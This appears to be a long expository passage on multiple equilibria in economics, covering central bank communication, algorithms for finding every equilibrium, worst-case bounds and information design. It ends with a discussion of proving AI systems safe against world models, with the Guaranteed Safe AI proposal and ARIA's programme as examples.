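Public information can do harm if it is inaccurate. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) studied people who want their actions to match both the truth and what others do. A public signal helps them predict what others will do, so they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants.

Suppose people put a weight of one quarter on being close to the truth and three quarters on being close to others, and that each has a private estimate with a mean squared error of 1. With no public signal, their actions also have a mean squared error of 1. Now suppose they also see a public signal with a mean squared error of 10. Someone who cared only about the truth would give it a weight of 9%, but in equilibrium everyone gives it 29%, and the mean squared error of their actions rises to 1.33.

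Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this result requires very poor public information. Whatever weight people put on matching each other, making the public signal more accurate can do harm only if its mean squared error is more than eight times that of private information. A public signal as accurate as private information is always better than none, and in the example it lowers the error from 1 to 0.68. A central bank with a large research staff should usually meet that standard. The factor of eight slightly understates the case for silence, though, because in this example a public signal is worse than none whenever its mean squared error is above 2.

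Experiments by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann also weaken the argument. Their subjects gave public signals more weight than equally accurate private ones, but less than the equilibrium predicts, which is consistent with people reasoning through only about two rounds. Morris and Shin's model also assumes that society gains nothing when people match each other, whereas in a bank run or a bond panic, coordinating on the good outcome is valuable in itself. And because the model has a single equilibrium, it concerns how accurately people act rather than which equilibrium they choose.

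### Announcements in laboratory economies

Economists have also tested central bank communication in learning-to-forecast experiments, where subjects forecast inflation and output or spending in a small New Keynesian economy. In *Central Bank Communication That Works* (2021), Oleksiy Kryvtsov and Luba Petersen found that the most effective announcement told subjects about past interest-rate changes. It reduced the volatility of their price forecasts by a third, of their spending forecasts by two thirds, and of inflation by half. Forward guidance and projections of future interest rates had less consistent effects. The announcements helped mainly by influencing the less accurate forecasters.

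The effect of a central bank's projections may depend on which variables it projects. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2021) compared several kinds of projection in *Coordinating Expectations through Central Bank Projections*. When the bank published inflation and output projections that assumed rational expectations, fewer subjects relied on past trends and forecasts moved toward the rational expectations equilibrium. Interest rate projections had little effect because subjects found them hard to use.

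Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen also tried projections that assumed people would keep forecasting from the past. This assumption was more realistic about the subjects, but the projections made inflation more volatile. Less sophisticated subjects copied them, and those who understood the economy used them to predict what the others would expect. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen concluded that a central bank should ignore people's irrationality when it prepares its projections. A bank that followed this advice would publish figures that it expects to be wrong at first, in the hope that they become more accurate as people adopt them.

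That strategy reduces trust in the bank if the economy does not follow its announcements. In the same experiment, larger forecast errors significantly reduced the bank's credibility when its projections were relatively complex. In *Stabilizing Expectations at the Zero Lower Bound* (2017), Jasmina Arifovic and Petersen found a similar problem when interest rates were stuck at zero. Announcing a temporarily higher inflation target did not stabilize the economy better than keeping the target constant. Because the economy recovered slowly, subjects kept seeing inflation below the announced target and lost confidence in the target. Anticipated government spending worked more reliably, perhaps because it raised demand even if nobody believed the target.

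## Computing every equilibrium of a model

A central bank that wants to steer people away from bad equilibria first has to know which equilibria exist. Most software tries to find only one equilibrium, which is a different task from finding several, finding all of them, or proving that none is missing. Kubler and Schmedders (2007), in *Competitive Equilibria in Semi-Algebraic Economies*, point out that the algorithms economists use for applied models of whole economies are never designed to look for every solution. These models might therefore always have several equilibria without anyone noticing.

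### Why more starting points are not enough

A typical solver starts from a guess and improves it until the equations hold. In the bank example it ends at 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the guess, so a user who tries many guesses will probably find all three. But the results don't show that there is no fourth. If a solver reaches an equilibrium from only 0.1% of possible guesses, a thousand random guesses have a 37% chance of missing it, and nobody can calculate this chance for an equilibrium they have not found.

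Another approach is to change a parameter gradually and follow the equilibrium as it moves. If the path bends back on itself, the model has several equilibria at the same parameter value. David Besanko and colleagues used this method in 2010 on a standard model of competition within an industry. To their knowledge, researchers had found a single equilibrium in every earlier application of that model, but they showed that several can easily arise.

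This method can still miss equilibria that lie on a separate path. Let c again be the share of depositors who believe the published forecast, so that the response is c·R(p), with R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. If we start at c = 0, where nobody withdraws, and raise c to 1, the equilibrium we follow stays at p = 0. The other two appear together at p = 3/4 when c reaches 8/9 and move to 1/2 and 1 as c rises to 1, but their path never meets the one at zero.

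### Reducing a model to one polynomial

Kubler, Schmedders and Renner (2014) explain in *Computing All Solutions to Polynomial Equations in Economics* that no method can find all equilibria for every type of model. The notable exception is models whose equilibria solve polynomial equations, which contain only sums and products of the variables. In the bank example, the equation is 2p³ − 3p² + p = 0. A cubic has at most three roots, so 0, 1/2 and 1 are all the equilibria.

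With several variables, computer algebra can often replace the equations with an equivalent set called a Gröbner basis, much as one eliminates variables from linear equations. Under mild conditions, one of the new equations contains a single variable, and the others give each remaining variable directly in terms of it.

Kubler and Schmedders illustrate this with two people who trade two goods. One person starts with ten units of the first good and the other with ten units of the second. The conditions for each person's best purchases, the two budgets and the balance of supply and demand reduce to one equation for the price p of the second good, where the two prices add up to 1:

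50p⁴ − 55p³ + 19p² − 2p = 0.

Its roots are 0, 1/5, 2/5 and 1/2. All except zero are equilibrium prices, and there are no others.

Most polynomials do not have such convenient roots, but a theorem by Jacques Charles François Sturm counts the real roots without finding them. It uses a sequence that starts with the polynomial and its slope. Each later term is the remainder from dividing the two terms before it, with the sign reversed. For the bank, the sequence is

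- 2p³ − 3p² + p
- 6p² − 6p + 1
- p/3 − 1/6
- 1/2.

The theorem requires endpoints that are not roots, so we count from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. At p = −1 the four signs are minus, plus, minus, plus, which gives three changes. At p = 2 all four are plus, which gives none. The difference is three, so there are exactly three roots between −1 and 2. If only 85% of depositors believe the forecast, there are two changes at −1 and one at 2, which confirms that the bank has a single equilibrium in that case.

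A computer can carry out these steps in exact fractions, so the count of equilibria is proven. Kubler and Schmedders also keep some of the economic parameters as symbols, which lets them prove results about many economies at once. When two people with a standard form of preferences (constant elasticity of substitution) trade two goods, there are never more than three equilibria. If the elasticities are below 10, at most about half a percent of the possible endowments and preferences produce more than one equilibrium. But with other preferences, it is possible to take any finite list of prices and construct an economy that has all of them as equilibria and still fits the polynomial method.

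### Following every solution

Gröbner bases quickly become unmanageable as the number of equations grows. In 2007, Kubler and Schmedders put the limit at about 10 to 15 equations, while applied models often have hundreds or thousands. In *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies* (2012), Judd, Renner and Schmedders used a numerical method that can handle up to a few dozen.

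The method, called all-solution homotopy, starts from an easy equation with known solutions and gradually turns it into the equation of interest. For the bank, the easy equation could be z³ − 1 = 0, which has three complex roots. The computer takes a weighted average of this equation and the bank's equation, shifts the weight toward the bank's equation in small steps, and updates all three roots after each step. If it loses none of them, it ends with every root of the bank's equation.

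Roots can collide or disappear along the way. For example, an equal mixture of z² − 1 = 0 and 5 − z² = 0 gives 2 = 0, which has no solution. Multiplying the easy equation by a random complex number prevents this with probability 1, because paths in the complex plane can go around a point that would block them on a line. With several equations, the computer follows as many paths as the product of their degrees, which is the largest number of isolated solutions they can have.

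Judd and colleagues applied this to two firms that each have loyal customers and also compete for 2,700 customers who compare prices. The conditions for an equilibrium become three polynomial equations with degrees 6, 10 and 10, so there are 600 paths to follow. Of these, 538 diverge to infinity and 62 reach solutions. Only 18 of the solutions are real, and nine of those contain negative values. Five more fail because a firm could gain from a small price change. In two of the remaining four, a firm could earn more at a very different price. This leaves two equilibria, in which one firm charges about 2.2 and the other about 25.2.

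The number of equilibria also depends on the size of the shared market, meaning the number of customers who compare prices. There is one equilibrium with 500 to 2,470 such customers, two with 2,481 to 3,020, and none with 3,021 to 3,317 unless firms choose their prices at random.

In an ordinary run, the software failed on 268 of the 600 paths. A higher-precision run had no failures and found the same 62 solutions. Such results are strong numerical evidence that the list is complete, but a proof would also have to bound the rounding errors.

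### Ruling out one interval at a time

Interval methods provide such bounds by testing a whole range of values at once, and they also work when the response function is not a polynomial. In the bank example, R never slopes downward, so no forecast from 0.36 to 0.40 leads to withdrawals above R(0.40) = 0.352. Every outcome is therefore below the forecast that produced it, and the interval contains no fixed point.

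The same test eliminates the intervals from 0.30 to 0.36, 0.22 to 0.30, 0.13 to 0.22, and 0.05 to 0.13. Because R is symmetric around 1/2, it also eliminates the five mirror-image intervals, which together cover 0.60 to 0.95.

Three intervals remain. From 0.40 to 0.60, the slope of R is between 1.44 and 1.5, so the gap R(p) − p rises by between 0.44 and 0.5 for each unit of p. At p = 0.45 the gap is −0.02475, so p must rise by between 0.0495 and 0.05625 for the gap to reach zero. That puts the fixed point between 0.4995 and 0.50625, which is inside the interval, and it is the only one there because the gap rises throughout. From 0 to 0.05, the slope of R is at most 0.285, so the gap falls throughout and is zero only at p = 0. By symmetry, the only fixed point from 0.95 to 1 is p = 1. The 13 intervals cover every possible forecast, so the bank has exactly three equilibria.

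The calculation around 0.45 is an example of the interval Newton method, which *Interval Newton Methods* (Kearfott, 1998) describes for any number of variables. With several variables, the intervals become boxes with one side for each variable. The method uses bounds on the slopes to calculate a new box that must contain every solution in the old one. The old box contains no solution if the two boxes do not overlap, and exactly one if the new box lies strictly inside it.

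If neither test succeeds, the computer splits the box and tries again. The algorithm in *Branch and Bound Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems* ends with a list of boxes that each contain exactly one solution and a list of tiny undecided boxes that contain any other solutions. In the bank example, the algorithm would leave an undecided box if c were exactly 8/9, because c·R(p) would then touch the line of correct forecasts at p = 3/4 without crossing it. For someone who needs a guarantee, a list of undecided boxes is more useful than a solver that stops without reporting them.

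These guarantees apply only to the initial box. That is enough for a share, which must lie between 0 and 1, but for inflation someone has to prove separately that no equilibrium lies outside the box. The number of boxes can also grow very fast, since dividing each of ten variables into ten parts gives ten billion boxes. The proof also depends on the software being correct, and the documentation of JuliaIntervals' *IntervalRootFinding.jl*, a free program for such searches, warns that some bugs may remain.

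### Bounding the equilibria of repeated games

Dynamic models can have infinitely many equilibria, so listing them all may be impossible. For repeated games, economists instead compute the set of payoffs that players can receive in equilibrium, using an idea called self-generation from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

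Suppose two firms choose a high or a low price each period. Each earns 2 if both prices are high and 0 if both are low. A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 3 in that period, while the rival loses 1. For simplicity, consider only plans in which the firms always charge the same price as each other. Let β be the discount factor, and measure a plan's value as (1 − β) times today's profit plus β times the value of its future. A firm gains 1 today by undercutting, so both charge the high price only if the future that follows high prices is worth at least (1 − β)/β more than the future that follows undercutting.

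With β = 0.3, the difference in future value has to be at least 2.33 for the firms to sustain a high price today. Future values lie between 0 and 2, so the difference is at most 2 and the firms cannot sustain a high price. A plan is therefore worth at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The future is then also worth at most 0.6, which lowers the limit to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and repeating this step brings the limit down to zero. Each limit is an outer bound, so every equilibrium value lies within it even if we stop after the first step.

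With β = 0.5, the difference only has to be 1. A promise of 2 and a threat of 0 are enough to sustain high prices, which are worth 2, and permanent low prices are worth 0. The values 0 and 2 support each other, so both are equilibrium values. They form an inner bound, which contains only equilibrium values. If the firms can coordinate on a public lottery (a sunspot), every value between 0 and 2 is also possible.

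*Computing Supergame Equilibria* (Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin, 2003) turned this reasoning into an algorithm that computes two sets, an outer one that contains every equilibrium value and an inner one that contains only equilibrium values. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* (Yeltekin, Cai and Judd, 2017) extended the algorithm to games in which conditions change, such as competition between firms that build up capacity. The outer set shrinks and the inner set grows with each iteration, so the distance between them bounds the remaining error.

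This check matters because equilibrium sets can change abruptly. In the example, high prices are possible when β is 1/3 but impossible when it is slightly lower. *An Algorithm for Two-Player Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2012) proves that, in two-player games where both players observe all past actions, the equilibrium set has at most three corners for each combination of actions. This limit makes the calculation much faster and sometimes allows an exact answer.

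Proving that an outcome cannot occur in any equilibrium requires the outer bound. Suppose a regulator wants to prove that firms cannot collude. A collusive outcome in the inner set would disprove this, but the absence of one would not prove it, because other equilibria may lie outside the inner set. If the outer set contains no collusive outcome, then no equilibrium is collusive, and the regulator can establish this without listing the equilibria. If the outer set is too large, the regulator may be unable to prove a true claim but will not accept a false one.

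### Linear approximations and neural networks

Linearising a model can remove some of its equilibria before the solver starts searching. The solver replaces the model with a straight-line approximation near one steady state and, as with the Blanchard–Kahn count, looks only for paths that stay close to it. In the bank example, linearising R at p = 0 gives a line with slope 0, whose only fixed point is p = 0, and linearising it at p = 1/2 gives a line with slope 1.5, whose only fixed point is p = 1/2. Some programs join several linear pieces, for example to represent the lower bound on interest rates. Okano shows that one of them, OccBin, still applies the usual rule against explosive paths in each piece, so it too selects a single path.

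Neural networks can represent curved responses, but training one to satisfy a model's equations normally produces one solution at a time. A small error shows that the network has approximately solved the equations, but not whether there are other solutions. Training may also lead to an equilibrium that people would never reach. For example, a program that adjusts the bank's forecast in small steps to reduce the squared gap (R(p) − p)² ends at 1/2 from any start between about 0.21 and 0.79, even though 1/2 is the one equilibrium that depositors cannot learn. Retraining from other starting points has the same weakness as restarting any other solver.

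### How hard the general problem is

Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast method can check a proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. A second equilibrium is easy to check once found, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no second one exists.

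Finding a single Nash equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because every finite game has at least one if players may randomize. This problem is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to the class PPAD and is as hard as any other problem in that class. A PPAD problem can be represented as a vast number of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path that starts there must end somewhere, and any such end counts as a solution, so a solution must exist. Each step along the path is easy to compute, but the path can be exponentially long.

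Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved the same for finding a stable machine-learning model when people react to its predictions. Retraining converges quickly if εL/m, which measures the strength of the feedback, is well below 1. Just above 1 the problem becomes PPAD-complete, even if the loss is the squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. The exact point depends on the precision required. With a tolerance of 0.001, their result already applies when εL/m is about 1.07, though fast methods exist for values closer to 1.

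The bank example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the outcome is 90% of the forecast plus 10% of R(p). The steepest slope is then 1.05 instead of 1.5, but the fixed points are still 0, 1/2 and 1. Every gap between forecast and outcome is also ten times smaller, so the solver needs ten times the precision. Any fixed-point problem, however hard, can be rewritten in the same way as a retraining problem barely above the threshold.

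Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a limit that holds whether or not PPAD problems are hard. If a company can learn about the feedback only by retraining its model, the number of rounds it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This limit applies to finding a single stable model, not to finding the stable mixtures that online learning produces.

Worst-case results mean that no known program can quickly handle every large model, but a particular model can still be easy. Thirteen intervals were enough for the bank, and if the slope of a response function is below 1 everywhere, the search can stop at the first equilibrium. Modellers can also simplify a large model until one of these methods can handle it. The proof of completeness then applies to the simplified model, and extending it to the original requires a bound on how much the simplification changed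 the responses.

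## Guarantees that hold at the worst equilibrium

When a model is too large for algorithms to list its equilibria, we may still be able to prove that even the worst one is tolerable. Nobody then has to predict which equilibrium will occur. If the worst one is not tolerable, a designer can sometimes remove it by changing the rules or the information people receive.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could achieve by telling everyone what to do. The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers choose between a highway that always takes an hour and a shortcut that takes x hours when a share x of them use it. The shortcut is never slower than the highway, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the trip lasts an hour. A planner would minimize the average trip time by sending half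 the drivers each way. The highway would still take an hour and the shortcut would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many proofs of such bounds share a structure, called a smoothness argument, that makes them hold well beyond equilibrium. In Pigou's example, the average travel time is C = x² + (1 − x). Suppose each driver considers following the planner's assignment while all the others stay where they are. Half would face a trip of x hours and half a trip of one hour, so the average would be (x + 1)/2. For every x from 0 to 1,

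(x + 1)/2 ≤ 3/4 + C/4.

In equilibrium no driver gains by switching, so C is at most (x + 1)/2. This implies C ≤ 3/4 + C/4, so C ≤ 1. More generally, if switching to the planner's assignment would cost people at most λ times the best total plus μ times the actual total, with μ below 1, then no equilibrium costs more than λ/(1 − μ) times the best total.

The inequality holds for every traffic pattern. The proof uses equilibrium only for the fact that drivers do not gain by switching to their assigned roads. On average, no-regret learners and people in a correlated equilibrium do not gain from this switch either, so the same bound applies to them, even if the learners never stop changing roads.

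Covering more kinds of behaviour can weaken the bound. Suppose four drivers choose among six roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. In one equilibrium, each driver takes a different road and every trip takes the minimum of one minute. In another, all four pick roads at random and the average trip takes 1.5 minutes. For finite groups of drivers on any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic, the smoothness bound is 5/2, and no smaller number holds for all such networks. If drivers accept trips up to 10% longer than their best alternative, the bound rises to about 2.9.

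For learners, the bound limits only the average over time. Roughgarden notes that having no regret does not preclude large oscillations. It also allows recurrent disasters. Suppose the four drivers all take the same road in periods 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each take a different road in all other periods. After 1,000 periods the average trip has taken 1.03 minutes and average regret is shrinking to zero, but the four-minute trips keep recurring. An average is a sensible measure of commuting time, because trip times add up, but not of bank failure, because a bank can fail only once.

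The ratio also depends on whether one measures outcomes in money or in utility. In Diamond's bank, the good outcome pays 1.68 times as much money as a full run. But a full run gives zero utility, so there is no finite ratio between the utilities.

### Bracketing every outcome of learning

Unlike drivers, who avoid crowded roads, depositors join a bank run because others do. In a game with strategic complementarities, a higher action by one person makes a higher action more attractive to the others. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that such games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and that the long-run outcomes of a wide class of learning processes lie between them. Their examples include arms races, price competition and some versions of the Diamond–Dybvig bank.

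The proof starts by supposing that everyone takes the highest possible action. Nobody's best response to any other behaviour is higher than their best response to this, so we can discard all actions above that response and repeat the step. The upper bound falls to the highest equilibrium, and the same procedure from below raises the lower bound to the lowest equilibrium. Learners end up between these two equilibria if they eventually stop taking actions that are worse than some alternative against everything others have done recently. People who average past outcomes, expect the last one to recur or update by Bayes' rule all meet this condition.

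For the bank with R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, the highest equilibrium is 1 and the lowest is 0, so the bracket rules out nothing. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their bounds can be this wide. If 10% of depositors never withdraw, however, the response is 0.9·R(p), and withdrawals can be at most 90%. Applying the response repeatedly lowers this bound to 87%, then 86%, and eventually 83%, the highest equilibrium. Each of these figures is a valid upper bound, so we can stop early, and we don't need to find the other equilibria.

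If 15% never withdraw, the limit falls to zero, and every learning process in the class ends with no withdrawals. This guarantee doesn't cover the time before learning settles. If depositors start by expecting a full run and then expect each outcome to recur, more than half withdraw in each of the first nine rounds, which few banks would survive. The guarantee also assumes that R includes everything that affects withdrawals. If bad news added 5 percentage points to withdrawals in every round, the highest equilibrium would rise from zero to about 85%.

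A narrow bracket is very informative. Milgrom and Roberts show that the highest and lowest equilibria coincide for firms that sell competing products and face one of several common forms of demand, so all these learning processes lead to the same prices from any starting point. The theorem does not apply to congested roads or to Muth's crop market, where people add less to the outcome when they expect it to be higher.

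### Information that removes the bad equilibrium

A designer who can't accept the worst equilibrium may be able to eliminate it. Partial implementation means that at least one equilibrium produces the desired outcome, and full implementation means that every equilibrium does. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) studies what a designer can achieve just by choosing what people know.

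In their example, investing costs Investor A 7 and Investor B 8. Each gains 3 if the other also invests, and 9 if conditions are good, which happens half the time. Only the designer observes conditions, and wants as many investors as possible. The designer could always advise A to invest, and advise B to invest whenever conditions are good and four fifths of the time when they are bad. If each expects the other to follow this advice, both do, and on average 1.9 of them invest. But if each expects the other not to invest, neither invests.

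Suppose the designer instead recommends that both invest whenever conditions are good and slightly less than half the time when they are bad. When the designer makes this recommendation, conditions are good about two thirds of the time. On average, A then gains 2 if both invest but loses 1 by investing alone, while B gains 1 if both invest but loses 2 by investing alone. Both could still refuse if the recommendation were public, so the designer sends private, numbered messages.

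An investor who receives message 1 is almost certain that conditions are good and invests whatever the other does. An investor with message 2 knows that the other may have message 1 and therefore invest, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number. The designer gives A the lower number about two thirds of the time. If A assumes that B invests only when B has the lower number, A gets 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, and so breaks even on average. Under the same assumption about A, B also breaks even, getting 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. Recommending investment slightly less often in bad conditions makes both strictly prefer to invest, and investing becomes the only equilibrium action for anyone who receives a numbered message.

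The designer can guarantee an average arbitrarily close to 1.5 investors, about 0.4 fewer than the first plan achieves when all goes well. The guarantee also requires that the designer can commit to the plan and that the investors do not compare messages. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) showed that for a large crowd of identical players, simple signals of the kind used in global games achieve the best outcome a designer can guarantee. A policymaker can thus deliberately create the private doubt that Morris and Shin had assumed.

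Regulators usually have to speak publicly to investors who already have private information. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) study stress tests in this setting, assuming that investors respond in whatever way is worst for the regulator. The best policy in their model makes all investors act alike but leaves them unsure how strong the bank is.

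A simplified version without private information shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose banks' strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A bank above 1 survives whatever investors do, and a weaker one survives only if enough people invest in it. Investors gain 1 if the bank survives and lose 3 if it fails, so they need at least a 75% chance of survival. If the regulator publishes every bank's strength, investors may abandon the half below 1. If it announces only whether a bank is above a pass mark set just over 2/3, slightly more than 75% of the banks that pass are above 1. Investing in a bank that passes is then worthwhile even if nobody else invests, and only about a third of all banks can fail. If the regulator could trust investors to coordinate well, it could pass every bank and none would fail.

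Inostroza and Pavan found that a pass/fail test is the best policy if investors who are more optimistic than others before an announcement are always more optimistic after it. If an announcement can reverse that order, more detailed disclosure may save more banks. Even when a pass/fail test is best, it can work better if it fails some banks that are stronger than others that pass, because investors then find it harder to work out how strong the passing banks are.

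In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) study coordination games in which a designer can release information over time. The designer stays silent while people choose the desired action and releases inconclusive public information if they start to switch away from it. This policy makes the best achievable equilibrium the only one, so guaranteeing an outcome doesn't require settling for a worse one. The designer also has no reason to abandon the policy later.

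### Monetary policies with a response to every deviation

A bank's promise to suspend payments is a planned response to behaviour that should never occur. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2010), in *Sophisticated Monetary Policies*, applied this principle to monetary policy, building on Marco Bassetto's 2005 approach. In their model, the central bank sets interest rates while the economy stays on the intended path. If people deviate, it switches to controlling the money supply, or to a rule that combines the two instruments.

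Suppose the inflation target is 2% and firms set prices before the central bank acts. If policy makes each firm want to match the others' price increases, any inflation rate is an equilibrium. Now suppose that when firms raise prices by 5%, the bank tightens money until a single firm would have done better with 3.5%. No firm then wants to join a 5% increase. If the bank's policy always puts a firm's best price increase halfway between the others' increase and 2%, then 2% inflation is the only equilibrium.

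Bassetto's approach requires the economy to have a workable equilibrium after every possible history. Alvarez (2008), in *Discussion of Sophisticated Monetary Policies*, contrasts this approach, which relies on incentives, with policies that exclude an outcome by leaving no equilibrium after it. Cochrane's complaint that the Taylor principle is a threat to blow up the economy applies much less to policies that rely on incentives. The premise is that the central bank can control what a single firm wants to do when the others deviate, and has committed to doing so.

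Atkeson and colleagues prove that such policies can make any desired competitive equilibrium the only one, and that this result holds under imperfect information. With pure interest-rate rules, the Taylor principle is neither necessary nor sufficient for uniqueness. The bank's response does no damage in equilibrium because the bank never has to carry it out. In *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, Christiano and Takahashi (2019) nevertheless call this version of the policy fragile and defend adding a different escape clause to a Taylor rule.

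### Policies that tolerate errors in learning

People can't necessarily learn an equilibrium just because it is unique. In *Robustifying Learnability*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2005) looked for interest-rate rules under which people reach the equilibrium even if their forecasting equations are wrong. They assume that the central bank knows the structure of the economy, here the New Keynesian model, but not which mistakes people will make. For each rule, they compute how large the error in the coefficients can be before learning fails. The table compares the rules that tolerate the largest errors with those that perform best once people have learned the equilibrium. The loss combines squared deviations of inflation, output and the interest rate.

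| What the rule responds to | Best-performing rule: tolerated error | Best-performing rule: loss | Most tolerant rule: tolerated error | Most tolerant rule: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 1.07 | 3.68 | 1.16 | 3.71 |
| Current data | 1.06 | 3.63 | 1.13 | 3.70 |
| Forecasts | 0.88 | 3.63 | 2.32 | 4.43 |

For rules that respond to past or current data, the extra tolerance is small and raises the loss by only 1% or 2%. For rules that respond to forecasts, the tolerated error more than doubles, but the loss rises by 22%. Taylor's original formula performs poorly on both measures, with a tolerated error of 0.85 and a loss of 5.69.

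The most tolerant forecast-based rule has coefficients very similar to those of some rules that tolerate almost no error. The central bank in the model can avoid those rules because it knows the economy exactly, but a real central bank might choose one by mistake. The tolerated errors depend on how much weight the calculation gives to errors in each coefficient.

### When the worst equilibrium is implausible

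Some protection, such as a credible promise to suspend payments, does not make ordinary outcomes worse. The objection to planning for the worst applies to protection that does. In the investment example, the plan without a guarantee attracts 1.9 investors if they coordinate well and none if they coordinate badly, so on average it attracts more than the guaranteed 1.5 unless the chance of bad coordination exceeds about 21%.

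A designer has little reason to give up anything to exclude an equilibrium that people cannot learn, such as p = 1/2 in the bank example. Even a learnable equilibrium may be unlikely. No group ended in a run on the laboratory bank that paid 1.33 for early withdrawal, so giving up returns to exclude a run there would have gained nothing.

To answer the complaint that worst cases are too extreme, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen seek protection only against errors too small for the data to reveal. This limit is reasonable for errors in coefficients, but it does not help with a bank run, where the good and bad equilibria are far apart and both consistent with the same facts.

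A designer who weights the bad equilibrium by its probability also needs a reliable estimate of that probability. When the laboratory bank paid 1.54 and its announcements were persistent, an estimate based on the groups of ten would have put the risk of a run at about one third, but every large group had a run.

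## What a safety proof must cover when people react to the system

Suppose a regulator requires that fewer than 20% of depositors withdraw in any round. For the bank with R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, it is easy to prove that one equilibrium meets this requirement, because no one withdraws if everyone expects no withdrawals. But the same bank also has equilibria in which 50% and 100% withdraw. The regulator therefore needs a proof that the requirement holds in every equilibrium the system can reach, not just in one.

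A proof that the requirement holds in one equilibrium is easily mistaken for a proof that it holds in all of them. A solver that starts from calm conditions finds p = 0, and a simulator trained on years without bank runs predicts another year without one. A proof that checks the requirement only against that prediction can be correct at every step and still cover only one of the three equilibria.

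A safety proof has to cover the states a system passes through as well as those where it might settle, because some systems never settle. Crop farmers who react too strongly to recent prices, for example, never reach an equilibrium, so any claim about "every equilibrium they can reach" is true only because there are none.

### Proving AI systems safe against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI systems supply a proof of safety, or at least a quantitative bound on the risk, because tests can miss serious failures. The approach needs a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model. For an AI that publishes withdrawal forecasts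 for the bank, the world model would contain R and the specification would be the 20% limit.

For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes risks with known odds, and using a set of them allows for uncertainty about the odds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using these sets to handle human behaviour. The model lists each person's possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification for every combination of them.

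This definition already asks for the stronger claim, but it leaves open how long the lists should be. If they include everything depositors could do at any time, they include everyone withdrawing at once, and no ordinary bank passes. If they include only what depositors do in calm times, the proof doesn't cover a run. People may also change their behaviour once the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate a safety record of a million miles. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for robots, pointing out that people's reactions shift with the robot's movements.

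Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly notes that engineers used formal verification to check the Perseverance rover's landing software for bugs, but had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. Dickson expects human minds to be even harder to model. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, for example, would first require knowing who will read it.

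Nora Ammann, who contributed to the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable where outcomes depend on individual people whose actions do not average out by the law of large numbers.

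Self-fulfilling beliefs widen this limitation. The thresholds of a million depositors average out, so R can be smooth and predictable. But averaging does not determine which fixed point of R occurs, and a public signal can move all the depositors in the same direction at once.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reported that £18 million had moved from that plan to tools for modelling and proof, and judged timely international agreement on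 gatekeepers less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in total funding and is shifting from cyber-physical applications to cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity largely avoids the problem of self-fulfilling beliefs because a proof about a firewall can cover every possible input, whatever attackers expect. For fields such as macroeconomics and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency would not rule out a bank run, because a model of the bank can be consistent and still allow one.

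### Defining the reachable set

To decide which states a proof must cover, we have to specify five things:

- the beliefs people might hold at the start;
- the rules by which they might revise those beliefs;
- the public signals they might see, including the system's own announcements;
- the shocks that might occur;
- the time horizon.

The reachable set contains every state the system could pass through within the horizon, under any allowed combination of starting beliefs, learning rules, signals and shocks. A state includes people's beliefs and actions. The system is safe if every state in this set meets the requirement.

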